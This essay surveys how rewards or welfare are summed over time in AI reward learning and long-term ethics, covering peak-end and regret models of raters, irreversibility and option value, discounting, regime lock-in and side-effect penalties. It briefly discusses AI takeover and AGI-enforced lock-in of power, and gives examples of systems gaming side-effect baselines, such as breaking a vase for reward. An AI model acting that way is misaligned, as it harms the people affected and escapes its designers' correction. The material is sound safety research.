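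*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) explicitly derives rewards for steps from judgements of whole trajectories. The method first uses the comparisons to estimate a return for each trajectory, then divides these returns among the steps. The reward for each kind of step is the average return per step of the trajectories that contain it, weighted by how many steps of that kind each trajectory has. For example, suppose one four-step trajectory has an estimated return of 8 and another has a return of 0. The first has three steps with sound pipes and one with a leak, and the second has one step with sound pipes and three with a leak. A sound step then gets a reward of 1.5 and a leaking step gets 0.5.

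Adding these rewards gives 5 and 3 instead of 8 and 0. The better trajectory still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. If the two trajectories had contained the same kinds of step in opposite orders, their totals would have been equal whatever the step rewards, even if raters preferred one order.

### Raters who remember the past

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward for a step depend on a hidden state that builds up as the rater watches, but they still add up the rewards. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has already collected a key, and the visible state gives only the agent's position. A Markov reward based on that state must be the same with or without the key. If the agent has collected the key in half the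 trajectories that reach the treasure, the best compromise is half the reward, and an agent trained on that would have no reason to collect the key.

Early and colleagues fit a neural network with a memory to overall scores for complete trajectories. The network supplies the agent's rewards and a memory that records whether it has the key. They report that it reconstructed the rewards accurately in five tasks, and that agents using it did at least as well as agents with direct access to the true rewards and hidden states. The scores came from a program that added up rewards of this kind, so the experiments show that the method can recover such a structure when it exists, but not whether human judgements have it.

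They also point out that the hidden state could represent a fact about the world, such as the key, or a fact about the rater, such as a memory bias. Fitting a network only to raters' verdicts doesn't show which it represents. If raters follow the peak-end rule, a more flexible model will reproduce their preference for good endings more faithfully than a plain sum would, which is an improvement only if good endings deserve the extra credit.

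Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons from real people. Their model gives each step a reward that depends on everything up to that point, then multiplies it by a weight that depends on the whole clip:

$$S = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

A model of this form can come close to the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the most intense step and half on the last.

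They trained agents with different reward models and measured how well the agents did at the intended tasks. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with the tasks' own rewards for comparison.

| Reward used in training | Mazes | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Markov, learned | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| History-dependent, unweighted | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
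| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The new model helped most in the mazes. On the robot arm, a history-dependent reward without the weights did worse than a Markov reward, so letting rewards depend on the past isn't enough by itself. The results measure success at the task, which is only indirect evidence about how people judge clips.

Two details limit what the results show about addition. First, the weights always add up to 1, so S is a weighted average, and if every step has the same reward, doubling a clip's length doesn't change its score. This doesn't matter when all clips have the same length, but using S to compare futures of different lengths would amount to duration neglect. Second, Kim and colleagues drop the weights when they train the agent, which then maximises an ordinary return of the history-dependent rewards.

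### Regret instead of summed reward

Another possibility is that raters look beyond the clip. In the *regret* model, they prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Let V be the highest expected return the system could achieve from a given state. If chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - [\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})]$$

Suppose raters watch a poor town with a well-run water supply and a rich town with a badly run one:

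| Clip | V at start | Rewards in the clip | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor town, well run | 22 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Rich town, badly run | 60 | 6 | 44 | 10 |

The summed-reward model predicts that raters will favour the rich town, while the regret model predicts that they will favour the poor one. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predicted people's choices between clips better than differences in summed reward did.

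This is evidence that people don't simply add up what they see in a clip, but not evidence against additive value, because V is itself an expected sum of rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models coincide when nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. No reward then remains after either clip, and the shared starting value cancels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* accordingly uses sums to simulate judgements of full trajectories, but acknowledges that longer trajectories make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

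Regret is a poor guide for comparing whole futures, since a society can make the best of terrible circumstances and still fare terribly. If raters judge by regret and an engineer fits a summed-reward model to their judgements, the engineer will mistake their approval of good decisions for evidence of high welfare. The model would give the poor town's steps higher rewards than the rich town's, even though the poor town's people are worse off.

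No alternative has replaced the sum. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives summed reward and regret as its two examples of preference models. *SP3O* objects that the regret model requires raters to know or estimate how good each action is compared with the alternatives, which may be unrealistic in complicated environments. It proposes a model between the two, in which raters infer from the clip what is likely to follow. As its title indicates, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to influence people to judge as the model assumes.

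### Single scores for long interactions

Developers of language models often avoid deciding how to add up steps, because a typical reward model reads a whole reply and gives it one score. A reply can then get credit for a conclusion that follows from its opening, much as someone judging Earned Rise can take account of the canals. Developers face the question again when they have to combine the scores of many replies in a conversation.

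Systems that check mathematical reasoning often score individual steps, for example by estimating the probability that each is correct. Developers may take the lowest score or multiply the scores, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Suppose proof A has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2, while proof B has ten steps at 0.9. Adding the scores ranks A higher, at 9.11 to 9.0, but taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores ranks B higher.

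| Rule | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.11 | 9.00 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Only the sum favours proof A, which probably contains an error. The sum also rewards padding, since every extra step with a positive score raises it. Of the other two rules, only the minimum can't be rewritten as a sum of some other per-step score.

Developers could also ask users weeks later whether a long interaction had done them good. The answers could reflect consequences that weren't visible at the time, such as whether a piece of advice worked, but they would rely on memory. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier research in which peak and final feelings predicted people's verdicts soon after an experience but became less informative somewhere between three and seven weeks later. After that, people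 relied more on general knowledge about such events than on details of the episode. Waiting might therefore weaken the peak-end effect without making the answers a better record of how people had fared. The everyday happiness study suggests that the wording of the question would matter too.

### Judging wholes that nobody has seen

The main practical argument for the sum is that it lets people's judgements of short clips determine the ranking of whole futures that nobody has seen. Suppose every step is one of ten kinds. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible futures of a hundred steps, far too many for raters to compare. But if a future's value is the sum of its steps' rewards, and each kind of step has the same reward whenever it occurs, ten numbers determine the ranking of all these futures. Raters can supply the information for those numbers by comparing clips of a few steps.

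Even then, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal the zero point, which matters when futures differ in length. To find it, raters would have to identify a neutral step, as the first axiom of Kahneman and colleagues requires, or compare clips of different lengths. Duration neglect makes people especially unreliable at comparing clips of different lengths.

An engineer can relax the sum gradually by letting the reward for each step depend on earlier steps too. If it also depends on the previous step, there are about a hundred numbers to learn, and if it depends on the previous two, about a thousand. If it depends on the entire history, there are as many unknowns as histories, and short clips leave almost all of them undetermined. Raters would need to judge whole futures, and those labels don't exist. They could read summaries of imaginary futures, but a summary of ten thousand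 years might take no longer to read than a summary of ten, which seems likely to encourage raters to neglect duration.

The saving in labels doesn't make the sum correct, and short clips can hide the error completely. Take a rater who uses the earlier 2-point bonus for ending higher than one began. In clips of two steps, this is exactly the same as giving 2 extra points for every upward move. A model that rewards upward moves will therefore fit all the rater's judgements of such clips. The two rules come apart in longer futures:

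| Future | Rater's verdict | Sum learned from two-step clips |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 5, 6 | 24 | 26 |
| 7, 6, 6, 6 | 25 | 25 |

The learned sum ranks the first future higher, but the rater prefers the second. More two-step clips would only confirm the wrong model. The engineer could discover the mistake by using the model to predict verdicts on four-step clips and then collecting those verdicts. Nobody can run such a test on futures that last centuries.

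## Irreversible losses that a long enough sum already counts

Adding up welfare over a whole future can fully count losses that nobody can undo, such as human extinction or a dictatorship that never falls, though many people think these are the clearest cases in which the method goes wrong. If such a loss is bad because people fare worse afterwards, it lowers the score of every later step, so the sum includes all of the harm.

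An irreversible change, as the term is used here, moves the world into a state, or a group of states, that it can't leave. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A wasted afternoon, for example, never comes back, but it needn't make next year any worse.

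### States that cannot be left

Take a society whose welfare is 5 at each of 100 steps. At the start of every step it has a 1 per cent chance of dying out, after which welfare is 0 for good. The expected total is

$$5\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{100}) \approx 314$$

Without the risk of extinction the total would be 500, so the risk lowers the expected total by 186. Halving the risk raises the expected total to about 392. If the disaster were instead temporary, with welfare falling to 0 for one step and then recovering, a 1 per cent chance of it at every step would lower the expected total by only 5. The two disasters are equally likely at first and equally bad in the step when they happen, but the permanent one lowers the expected total 37 times as much. This difference follows from a Markov reward of 5 in one state and 0 in the other, without any special penalty for irreversibility.

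A society can also get stuck in a state that is merely worse than it could have been. If welfare falls to 3 instead of 0, the expected loss from the same 1 per cent risk is about 75. The society could also get stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which case the evaluator needs the average welfare over the cycle.

The hard part is deciding what the permanent state is worth. When Ord compared existential risk with other changes, he treated the future after a catastrophe as worth roughly nothing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill questions this. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually build a civilisation. If none does, he gives about even odds that aliens will settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, our region has only a one in four chance of staying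 empty. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would then be worth 75 per cent less than if the region were certain to stay empty.

An AI takeover raises the same question, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long run has to believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to judge between two human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one by China.

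An expected sum can also compare extinction with a permanent but mediocre future. In the Forethought series, MacAskill supposes for illustration that we have an 80 per cent chance of survival and that the future, if we survive, will be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value to the expected sum, since 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add the same amount. This comparison leaves out how easily anyone could do either, which MacAskill considers the weakest point in his case for improving the futures in which we survive.

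### Waiting to find out

An irreversible choice can also be bad because people make it before they know enough. In 1974, the economist Claude Henry worked out this case, as did Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The preference for waiting in their results comes from the sum itself, so the results are not an argument for adding something to it.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to deploy a new technology that nobody can withdraw. Deploying now gives 9 at the first step, then either 10 or −10 with equal chance. Holding back gives 4 at the first step and reveals whether deployment would give 10 or −10. The planner can then deploy and get that value, or stay at 4.

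| Choice | Total if it turns out well | Total if it turns out badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 19 | −1 | 9 |
| Hold back, learn nothing, stay at 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold back, learn, then choose | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Deploying scores 9. Waiting scores 8 if the planner ignores learning and 11 if the planner counts it, so a planner who ignores learning deploys when waiting would be better. Both calculations add up the same scores, but the first compares fixed sequences of actions and the second compares policies, which can respond to news.

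Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two amounts that people often confuse. The *quasi-option value* is what learning adds if the planner waits, here 11 − 8 = 3. The net gain from waiting is the expected total from waiting and learning minus the best expected total if the choice were now or never, here 11 − 9 = 2. Being able to deploy later can also have value without learning, but here it has none, because deploying at the second step without learning gives 0 on average and staying gives 4. All of these amounts are differences between expected totals, so adding 3 for flexibility to the total of 11 would count the same benefit twice.

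Irreversibility matters because it prevents the planner from acting on what deployment reveals. If people could withdraw the technology after a bad result and return to 4, deploying now would be worth 9 + 7 = 16, and waiting would be a mistake.

Waiting helps only if people learn something by it, a condition included in the OECD's guidance on weighing costs and benefits. Suppose the planner runs a trial that gives the right answer with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.8, deployment is worth 6 on average after a favourable result, so the planner deploys after a favourable result and stays at 4 after an unfavourable one. The expected total is 4 + 5 = 9, no better than deploying at once. If *q* is below 0.7, deployment is worth less than 4 even after a favourable result, so the trial can't change the decision and has no value.

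The planner also needs to keep control of the decision. If somebody else might deploy the technology during the wait, before anyone learns the result, the expected total falls by 7 times the probability that they do. Waiting is worse than deploying immediately if that probability exceeds about 29 per cent.

### When better information favours using options up

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that, for all-or-nothing choices, the prospect of better information never favours the irreversible act. Information is useless after that act because nothing remains to decide. It can make waiting more valuable, so if waiting was already the better choice, it remains so.

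Hanemann (1989) also notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that choices of degree are more complicated. The expected result holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can turn any share of some farmland into highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they pave at first. But the result can fail for someone who spreads their wealth over three periods. Better information may not lead them to save more, even though spending is irreversible and saving keeps options open.

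An example shows why it may not. Savings keep their value from the first period to the second, then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. The person scores their spending in each period and adds up the scores. The table gives the share of wealth saved in the first period, depending on whether the person learns the return before or after choosing how much to spend in the second period.

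| Score for spending *c* | Learns after deciding | Learns before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| √*c* | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| −1/*c* | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. But the person can also expect to do better later with the same savings, which is a reason to spend more now. The second effect is stronger when the value of extra spending falls quickly as spending rises. With a logarithmic score, the two effects cancel out.

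Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such failures are unusual. They accept the savings example but attribute it to a strong desire to keep spending even over time, and their simulations suggest that dislike of risk is not the cause. They argue that better information does favour flexibility when people care mainly about total benefits and little about their timing.

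They also show that it can be hard to tell which choice is more flexible. A factory has to order its machines before it knows how much it will want to produce. A small order leaves it more room to adjust if workers can easily replace machines, but a large order leaves more room if they can't. So a fixed bonus for "keeping options open" could reward the wrong order, and it would push the second saver in the table to save too much. An expected sum doesn't need this bonus because it already includes the value of what people could later do with each choice.

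### How evaluations miss permanent losses

An evaluator can accept all this and still overlook an irreversible loss, often because of a simplification made before any adding begins.

A common mistake is to replace a spread of outcomes with a single forecast. If deployment at the second step could yield 10 or −10, a planner who uses the average predicts 0. Learning which it will be then seems pointless, and the planner deploys for 9 instead of waiting for 11. Arrow and Fisher begin with a related complaint from the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage had treated probabilistic effects as certain.

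A short horizon causes more obvious errors. A planner who counts only the first step compares 9 with 4 and never considers the possible −10. If a loss of 1 per step begins at step 500 and never ends, an evaluation of only the first 499 steps leaves it out.

Discounting can hide the same loss even when the horizon is endless. With γ at 0.99, the loss counts today as

$$0.99^{499}\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.99^{499}}{0.01} \approx 0.66$$

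If the discount factor γ is low enough, a permanent loss of 1 per step starting at step 500 counts for less than a single loss of 1 now, so a planner would accept it to avoid one bad step today. With γ at 0.999, the same loss counts as about 607. Without discounting, it reaches 9,501 by step 10,000 and keeps growing.

The choice to wait for information also depends on discounting. If γ applies to the second step, waiting is worth 4 + 7γ and deploying is still worth 9, so waiting is better only if γ is above 5/7. When the steps are ten years apart, a discount rate of about 3.4 per cent a year is enough to reverse the decision.

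Discounting is harmless when γ only stands for the chance that the future continues, but γ then has to change when a planner's actions change that chance. If γ stays at 0.99 after people have halved a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the evaluation leaves out the benefit of the lower risk. If the model already contains extinction as a state, discounting for it as well counts the risk twice.

### Discounting welfare itself

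Discounting future money is easier to justify than discounting future welfare. If people are richer in fifty years, an extra £100 will probably do less for them than for us. That doesn't mean an equally bad headache will matter less then.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces on the path. If a child will cut herself on them, it makes no difference whether she does so in a week, a decade or a century. A cut a century from now may be harder to predict, but an expected sum accounts for that by giving it a lower probability, without making the pain count for less.

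Someone who discounts welfare could answer that we are allowed to care more about people close to us in time, as we are about our own families. They could add that, without discounting, the interests of a vast number of future people might oblige us to give up nearly everything. Both are serious considerations, but they concern how much we owe to future people. A limit on the sacrifices that morality can demand would address the second worry without implying that the child's injury is less bad.

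People who disagree about discount factors may still need to make a joint decision. If one person uses 0.99 and another uses 0.999, and both face the permanent loss from step 500, the first values the loss at 0.66 and the second at 607, for an average of about 304. If they instead averaged their discount factors to 0.9945, the loss would count as only about 12. The more patient person therefore has nearly all the influence over permanent losses when they average their valuations, but loses most of it when they average their factors.

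Bahmani and colleagues add up people's discounted totals, which gives the same result as averaging them. Their algorithm for the long run therefore finds the strategies that are best for the most patient person, then uses the next most patient person's preferences to choose among those. In their hotel example, a planner who recalculates every year, restarting the discounting each time, never expands the hotel because the best date is always two years away. The owners' combined total is then 13.5 instead of about 14.1. According to Bahmani and colleagues, Pitis showed in 2023 that no Markov reward can represent such a combination of different time preferences, but recording the number of elapsed steps in the state again solves the problem for the hotel.

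### How AI could make early choices last

A sum over the long run gives great weight to permanent losses, if there are any. Many people who accept that extinction lasts think the effects of most other actions will wash out over time. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill looks for exceptions. An exception must be an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

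MacAskill's most detailed example depends on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. A dominant government trains such a system to understand and enforce a constitution, then gives it power over police and military robots. The government stores copies in many places so no single disaster can destroy the system. Later versions may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still uphold the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

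Other technologies could remove the usual causes of change. Rulers might live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. They might design their successors to share their values, so that nobody wants to rebel. A believer might edit their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing left to discover. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them.

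A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then secure another forty. If they had, say, a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years. Each period is twice as long as the one before and only 10 per cent less likely to be completed, so the later periods make up most of the expected sum even though the regime will probably fall before completing them.

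But this relies on the regime's yearly risk of losing power falling as it ages. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent per decade, the regime would last only about a century on average. The history of constant upheaval suggests that the risk would stay steady. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that upheaval can end, so the argument depends on whether the new technologies would remove its causes.

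*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a LessWrong post, makes the same case, and one reader objected that self-modification and designed beings would make society less stable. The objection seems plausible if many groups design minds for different purposes, since values could then change faster than they do now. MacAskill's conclusion is more convincing if a few people control the technology and want things to stay the same. He isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he expects developments this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

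Lasting effects can also be good. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the American founders could persist for an extremely long time if they shape the institutions that AI systems later enforce. A sum would count that as a gain if it made people better off. But anyone who wants to make good values permanent faces the same choice as the planner with the new technology, and may learn too late that the values were wrong. The Forethought series therefore includes explicitly temporary commitments among its proposals for keeping options open.

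MacAskill avoids defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because rulers who could change society but never do would produce the same long-run result. The sum of welfare scores is also the same whether change is impossible or just never happens, if people fare equally well at every step.

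## Valuing options that are kept but never used

The people in Open and Closed live through the same events and fare equally well, but only the people in Open could still change course after step 1. If Closed is worse, an option can matter even when nobody uses it.

John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. He wakes beside someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Locke's point was that the man stays willingly although he is not free to leave. The people of Closed are in much the same position. We can agree that they lack a freedom and still ask whether that makes their future worse.

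### Does freedom of choice have value of its own?

The economist Amartya Sen argues that having an option can make people better off even if they never use it. His best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. Sen concludes that how well off people are depends on their *capabilities*, the things they are able to do and be, as well as on what they end up doing.

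A common view in economics is that a set of options is worth as much as its best member. If someone would always order tea, adding coffee to the menu makes it no better for them. The view allows that extra options can benefit people who might learn something or change their minds, but an expected sum already counts that benefit, as it did for the planner who waited. On this view, if nobody in Open would ever have a reason to leave, the unused option to leave adds no value.

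We can't use the fasting example to decide between the two views, because someone who fasts usually has a purpose that a starving person lacks, so their lives differ in more than their options. Closed is a purer test, since nobody there tries the door or feels trapped. If a ruler locked the door, though, part of our objection may be that he had no right to. We can remove that objection by supposing that a rockfall blocked the way out and nobody did wrong. Anyone who still thinks Closed is worse must value the option itself. For many people the intuition is probably weaker in this case, though it need not disappear.

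People sometimes also want to give up an option for good. A couple may want their marriage to bind them, and a society may want its ban on slavery to be permanent. If the people of Open can't bind themselves, they lack an option that the people of Closed may have had at step 1.

Suppose that freedom of choice does matter. Somebody still has to measure it. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer:

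1. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

The only rule that satisfies all three axioms is to count the options. This means {a, b} must tie with {c, d}. The first axiom makes {a} tie with {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. A larger set always ranks above a smaller one. For example, {b, c} ranks above {b} by the second axiom, and adding a to both makes {a, b, c} rank above {a, b}.

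The third axiom, which has the same form as Debreu's independence condition, is the easiest to doubt. Someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only by red bus. If both can also take a blue bus, the axiom implies that they still have equal freedom, although a train and a bus seem to offer more choice than two buses. Sen objected instead that counting treats three dreadful options as equal to three excellent ones. Weighting options by their quality would avoid this, but then we would have to know which options are good before we could measure freedom.

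### Tasks that depend on what could happen

An AI system can respect people's options only if its objective depends on what could happen. Skalse and Abate study modal tasks, which have such objectives. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Besides the current state s and action a, a *modal reward function* takes the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each action:

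$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$$

For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't return to the start.

An ordinary reward is *contingently equivalent* to a modal one if both rank all policies the same way in a given environment. It is *robustly equivalent* if they do so in every environment with the same states and actions. Skalse and Abate call a modal reward *vacuous* if some ordinary reward matches its ranking everywhere, so that the dependence on τ makes no real difference. They prove that every modal reward has a contingently equivalent ordinary reward, but that only vacuous modal rewards have a robustly equivalent one.

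The proof takes two lines. Once τ is fixed, the modal reward depends only on s and a, so it is an ordinary reward. The second half follows from the definition of "vacuous". A small example is enough to show that a task people care about isn't vacuous.

Suppose a system can switch a town's water supply from a reservoir to a river or a well, and then leaves it there. In one town only the switch to the river could be reversed, and in a second town only the switch to the well. If the task is to remain able to switch back, the system should choose the river in the first town and the well in the second. But a given choice produces the same states and actions in both towns, so an ordinary reward gives it the same return in both. The reward therefore ranks the two choices the same way in both towns and must be wrong in at least one of them.

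As with the rewards for tree-shaped environments, a contingently equivalent reward is enough to compare Open with Closed on paper but is little help to an engineer. The engineer would have to list by hand every state from which the start can be reached, and make a new list for each environment.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a method, which they did not implement, in which the agent learns what it could do while it learns the task. It estimates both how well it could get back to the start and the value of its actual policy. The designer then multiplies the task's reward by a factor that is 0 when return is impossible and close to 1 when it is easy. This works for positive rewards. If the task gives a reward of -1 per step, though, the factor would remove that penalty in states from which the agent cannot return, giving it a reason to go there.

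A second example in the sketch penalises being close to danger. Suppose arriving in an unsafe state counts as 1, the task ends there and the discount factor is 0.7. A state one step from danger loses 1 point, one two steps away loses 0.7 and one five steps away loses 0.24. Skalse and Abate prefer this to penalising only the unsafe states because a simulation used for training may understate how easily the agent could enter them by accident. That reason concerns what might happen, so someone who thinks options matter only through their use can accept it too.

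### Penalties for closing off the future

Researchers had already built rewards of this type to prevent side effects, meaning damage that a system does because its reward function leaves something out. A robot might break a vase while fetching a box if its reward mentions only the box. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, measures how easily an agent in state x could get to state y:

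$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x, y)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. If γᵣ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81 and an unreachable one has 0. As γᵣ approaches 1, the measure becomes the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state b and averages the losses over all states:

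$$d(s, b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y} \max\{\text{reach}(b, y) - \text{reach}(s, y),\ 0\}$$

Suppose a room has three vases that the robot can break but not mend, and nothing else changes. With all three intact, the robot can reach eight arrangements of whole and broken vases. The table uses γᵣ = 1 and the intact room as the baseline.

| Vases broken | Arrangements still reachable | Penalty | Base-2 logarithm of the number reachable |
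|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the baseline state is still reachable. It would reach its maximum once the first vase broke, so a robot that had to break one would have no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability gives the robot a reason to spare them, though each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With the logarithm, every broken vase would add the same amount.

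Much depends on the baseline, and each of the obvious choices has a known failure.

| Baseline | What the system might do wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Stop a person from eating their lunch, because eating is irreversible |
| The state if the system had never acted | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back to break as it would have done anyway |
| The state if the system did nothing at this step | Open a front door on its way out and leave it open, because an open door is now the baseline |

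*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports tests on small grid worlds in which relative reachability combined with the third baseline avoided the bad incentives under study, while simpler combinations did not. The tests were designed to display those incentives, so success in them is weak evidence that the method avoids incentives nobody had thought of.

The baseline also determines how large the total penalty for a lost option is in a long future. If the baseline is the starting state and the designer subtracts the penalty at every step, Closed incurs it for the locked door at steps 2, 3 and 4. Under the third baseline, Closed incurs it once, because doing nothing afterwards wouldn't bring the option back. Over 10,000 steps, Closed would incur 9,999 penalties under the starting-state baseline and one under the third. Someone who thinks that being able to leave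 matters in every decade needs the repeated penalty, while the single penalty suits someone who objects to the act of locking the door.

A related method, *attainable utility preservation*, comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. It measures what a system could achieve under a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return that the system could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. With positive auxiliary rewards, the system receives

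$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards and doing nothing leaves 10 attainable under each. Locking a door lowers the second to 4, so the fraction is 6/20, or 0.3. If λ is 10, the penalty is 3, and the system locks the door only if doing so brings at least 3 more points for the task. Unlocking a different door might raise the second from 10 to 16, and the penalty would again be 3. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising changes in both directions helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. It also protects whatever doing nothing would leave in place, so a system that found people in Closed would have a reason to leave them there.

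The argument for the method is instrumental. A designer who may have written the wrong reward function wants to be able to correct it later, and a system that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can often still pursue the right one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards led to cautious but effective behaviour. In a range of grid worlds, versions of the method compared favourably with a method that preserves reachability.

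These methods come from an earlier stage of the research. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a larger set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that one random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects. In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding a system for staying able to do possible future tasks. They left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, to keep the system from interfering with other people.

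*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ during use, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A simple rule of this kind raises λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.05 after each acceptable one, so the changes balance when one outcome in twenty is bad. This guarantee suits frequent, recoverable mistakes but offers little protection against a loss that is permanent the first time it happens.

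### From the system's options to people's

Both penalties measure what the AI system can still do. Heitzig and Potham object to taking the system's perspective. If the system locks people in and keeps the key, it may still be able to reach every state even though the people can't leave.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose making human power the system's whole objective. Their 2026 paper derives a similar measure from axioms. The system needs a world model that gives the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each outcome. It also needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, including their mistakes. It doesn't try to learn which goals people actually have, because goals change and behaviour is a poor guide to them.

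A goal is a set of states, such as "the town has two working pumps". In the 2026 version, a person's capability C to attain a goal is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γₕ times the expected capability at the next step. If γₕ is 0.9, a goal that the person would certainly attain in two steps has a capability of 0.81. Power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

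The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. In the next table, the goals are different final outcomes, and there is no delay.

| What the person can do | Sum of C² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes for sure | 2 | 1 |
| Get one fixed outcome, whatever they do | 1 | 0 |
| Aim at any of four outcomes, each with a one-half chance | 1 | 0 |
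| Watch chance pick one of four outcomes | 1/4 | −2 |

If every option is certain, this ranking agrees with Pattanaik and Xu's, since more options mean more bits. The argument is similar too. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, the names of the goals don't matter. Another axiom is independence, applied to goals instead of times. Debreu's theorem then gives a sum over goals.

### Adding up power

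The next step combines people. The per-step number that the system accumulates is

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

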